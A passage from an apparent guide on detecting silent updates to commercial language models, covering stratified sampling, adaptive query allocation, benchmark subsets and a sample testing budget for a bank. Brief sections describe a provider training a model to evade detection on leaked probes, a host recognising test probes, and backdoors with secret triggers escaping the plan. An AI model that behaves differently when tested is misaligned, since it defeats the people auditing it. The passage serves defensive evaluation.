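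### Covering the ways people use a model

A random sample of real messages represents the users overall, but it may include too few messages from a small group to reveal a fault that affects only that group. Suppose 1% of the bank's messages are in Polish, and the update garbles one Polish answer in five. A random sample of 400 messages has a 45% chance of containing no garbled answer. If the bank reserves 20 of the 400 places for Polish messages, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 1%.

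Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and the groups are strata. For a language model, useful strata are topics, languages and formats, such as short questions, long documents and tables. Combining ten topics, five languages and four formats makes 200 groups, so 400 inputs would leave only two for each. The bank would do better to set a separate minimum for each topic, language and format, because every message counts toward one of each.

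Polish now makes up 5% of the sample but only 1% of the traffic, so the bank has to give each Polish answer about a fifth of the usual weight when it estimates the overall rate. Also, 20 Polish messages reliably reveal only common faults. The bank needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of Polish answers.

### Moving queries to where the answers vary

The evaluator can also adjust the strata as the answers come in. Chen, Cai and colleagues developed a method for this in *Did the Model Change?* (2021), after testing commercial APIs for speech, sentiment and facial expressions in 2020 and again in 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of API and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on spoken digits fell by 7 points, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often.

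To catch such details, Chen and colleagues estimate how often the API gives each label to each kind of input. They divide the inputs by correct label and difficulty. If stratum k makes up a share w_k of the inputs, the best way to divide N queries is

n_k = N × w_k σ_k / Σ_j w_j σ_j, where σ_k² = 1 − Σ_i q_i²

Here q_i is the share of the stratum's inputs that receive label i. The uncertainty σ is zero if all the inputs receive the same label.

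For example, suppose half of a set of pictures show dogs and half show cats. The API labels 98% of the dogs and 60% of the cats correctly, and labels the rest as the other animal. The uncertainty is 0.20 for dogs and 0.69 for cats, so out of 100 queries, 22 should go to dogs and 78 to cats.

Nobody knows σ before the test, so the algorithm, MASA, first sends two inputs from each stratum. After that it always picks the stratum with the highest value of

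(w / n) × [ σ̂ + (a / n)^(1/4) ]

where n is the number of queries the stratum has had, σ̂ is the current estimate of σ and a is a constant. The second term in the brackets is large when n is small, which stops the algorithm from neglecting a stratum because its first two answers happened to match.

MASA needed less than half as many queries as random sampling to reach the same error, and in some cases 90% fewer. But it was designed for APIs that return labels from a fixed list. To use it on a language model, an evaluator would have to sort the answers into a few categories, such as "answered", "refused" and "wrong". MASA also sends few queries to strata where the answers hardly vary, so it is better at measuring a common shift than at finding a rare fault in an otherwise reliable stratum.

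### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Evaluators often check general abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, many with thousands of questions each. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making benchmarks smaller. It cites evidence that less than 20% of the questions in sets such as MMLU can give nearly the same result as the whole set, but concludes that no reduction is safe for every benchmark. A subset that ranks models correctly overall may still reverse the order of two models with close scores, and two versions of the same model usually have close scores.

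*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) studies farthest-first selection, which spreads out a subset by repeatedly adding the dataset least like those already chosen, much as ESF chooses its prompts. The paper derives bounds under which ranking errors shrink as coverage improves.

Choosing the questions has a cost of its own. *Scales++* (2025) selects them by their content, without needing other models' scores. If this takes ℓ model calls for each of N questions, and the subset has k questions, then testing m models takes

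km + ℓN

calls. With 10,000 questions, one call for each and a subset of 200, comparing two versions takes 10,400 calls instead of 20,000. Over 50 versions, the total is 20,000 instead of 500,000. A subset is therefore worth the effort mainly for someone who tests many updates, provided it still works on the later ones.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. Drawing questions at random and predicting the missing results with a regression worked better than most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than the ones used to set up the method, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues also devised a correction that consistently beat this average,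 even on stronger models, but the gains were modest.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) picks whole benchmarks to predict the scores on others. In a test on models released later, predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar model families. The test used only one split between older and newer models per setting, and how fast a selection goes out of date is still unknown. The paper suggests running the full evaluation from time to time.

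Subsets can also miss damage, because some methods keep only questions that are hard or that separate earlier models from one another, and drop the ones that every model answered correctly. After a faulty update, a model may fail those easy questions. For example, a bug that corrupts the output, like the ones in Claude in 2025, could spoil an answer to simple arithmetic. An evaluator should therefore keep some easy questions and add a random sample of questions to any subset chosen using older models.

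### A plan for 1,000 queries

Suppose the provider keeps both versions available for a week, and the bank can send 1,000 queries to each. The bank could divide the queries as follows. The last column lists changes the bank would have about an 80% chance of detecting.

| Part | Queries to each version | Inputs | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-model check | 50 | Five border inputs, ten times each | Whether the new version is live |
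| Representative inputs | 440 | Customers' messages, roughly in proportion to traffic | A rise in bad answers from 5% to 10% |
| Named risks | 240 | 80 prompts for each of three risks | A rise from 5% to 20% in one of them |
| Adaptive search | 100 | Two runs of a diffing agent | Possible differences to check |
| Held-out confirmation | 170 | 85 new prompts for each of two suspected differences | A rise from 5% to 20% on prompts of that kind |

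The bank should run the identical-model check first because it can make the other 950 queries unnecessary. The check uses five border inputs, on which the old version is tied between answers, and an update should break most of these ties. If the five inputs still give the same mix of answers, the bank may be comparing the old version with itself and should ask the provider whether the update is live. The bank must find the border inputs on the old version beforehand, which takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs.

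For the named risks, the bank might choose unsuitable investment advice, disclosure of another customer's details, and agreement with a customer who is plainly wrong. It can test each one at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If nothing has changed, it has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, but a false alarm at this stage only uses some of the confirmation queries.

The agent can start from the answers the bank has already collected and follow up on the pairs that differ most. The bank should not add the agent's results to its estimate of the overall rate, because the agent chooses prompts to find problems, and those prompts are not typical of customers' messages.

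For the confirmation, the bank first puts each suspected difference into words. Someone then writes new prompts, and the judge scores the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Testing each of two differences at the 2.5% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or below, but it reduces the power to detect a rise from 5% to 20%, which falls to about 77%. If there is nothing to confirm, the bank can use the 170 queries for more customer messages.

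Even a perfect result would leave a good deal open. Only the 440 representative messages support a claim about customers in general. If none of the new version's answers to them is bad, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.68%. At 10,000 messages a day, that still allows up to 68 bad answers daily. The chance that all 440 miss a fault depends on how common it is:

| Share of messages with the fault | Chance that 440 messages miss it |
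|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 96% |

Adding the 170 spare queries lowers the limit from 0.68% to 0.49%, and using all 1,000 queries on random messages would lower it only to 0.30%. If the judge catches 77% of bad answers, as Kaplan's did on medical advice, the 0.68% limit rises to 0.88%. For each named risk, 80 clean answers are consistent with a bad-answer rate of up to 3.7% on prompts of that kind. The plan would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

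### Refreshing the probes and keeping them private

Customers' questions change over time, so last year's messages represent this year's customers less well. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured the effect of this aging with 19 open models and 12 benchmarks. Recent evaluations consistently predicted near-future performance better than older ones, which also produced larger worst-case errors.

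The bank could replace a third of its representative messages at each update and keep the rest for continuity. It should collect the current version's answers to the new messages before the next update, because the provider may withdraw that version soon afterward. It should also keep the judge and the sampling settings the same, because Ling and colleagues warn that changes to the test procedure can alter a comparison between models. If the bank wants a new judge, it can have that judge rescore the saved answers.

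Keeping the probes private matters because a developer can train on known ones, by accident or on purpose. Bai and colleagues tested the deliberate case by giving a simulated attacker half of their sensitive prompts. As the attacker trained the altered model to keep its old answers to those prompts, the detection rate fell to zero with one leaked prompt but dropped only slightly with prompts the attacker had not seen.

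Every query shows the probe to the provider, so no probe stays fully private after its first use. ESF and RESF both assume a trusted third party that stores a large pool of prompts and hands out a few at a time. The bank can do something similar on a small scale by holding back some probes and retiring its most revealing ones after use. Hoque and colleagues also found that more sensitive probes are easier for a dishonest host to recognize. An evaluator who distrusts the host should therefore include ordinary messages in the change test as well, even if that takes 41 queries instead of five.
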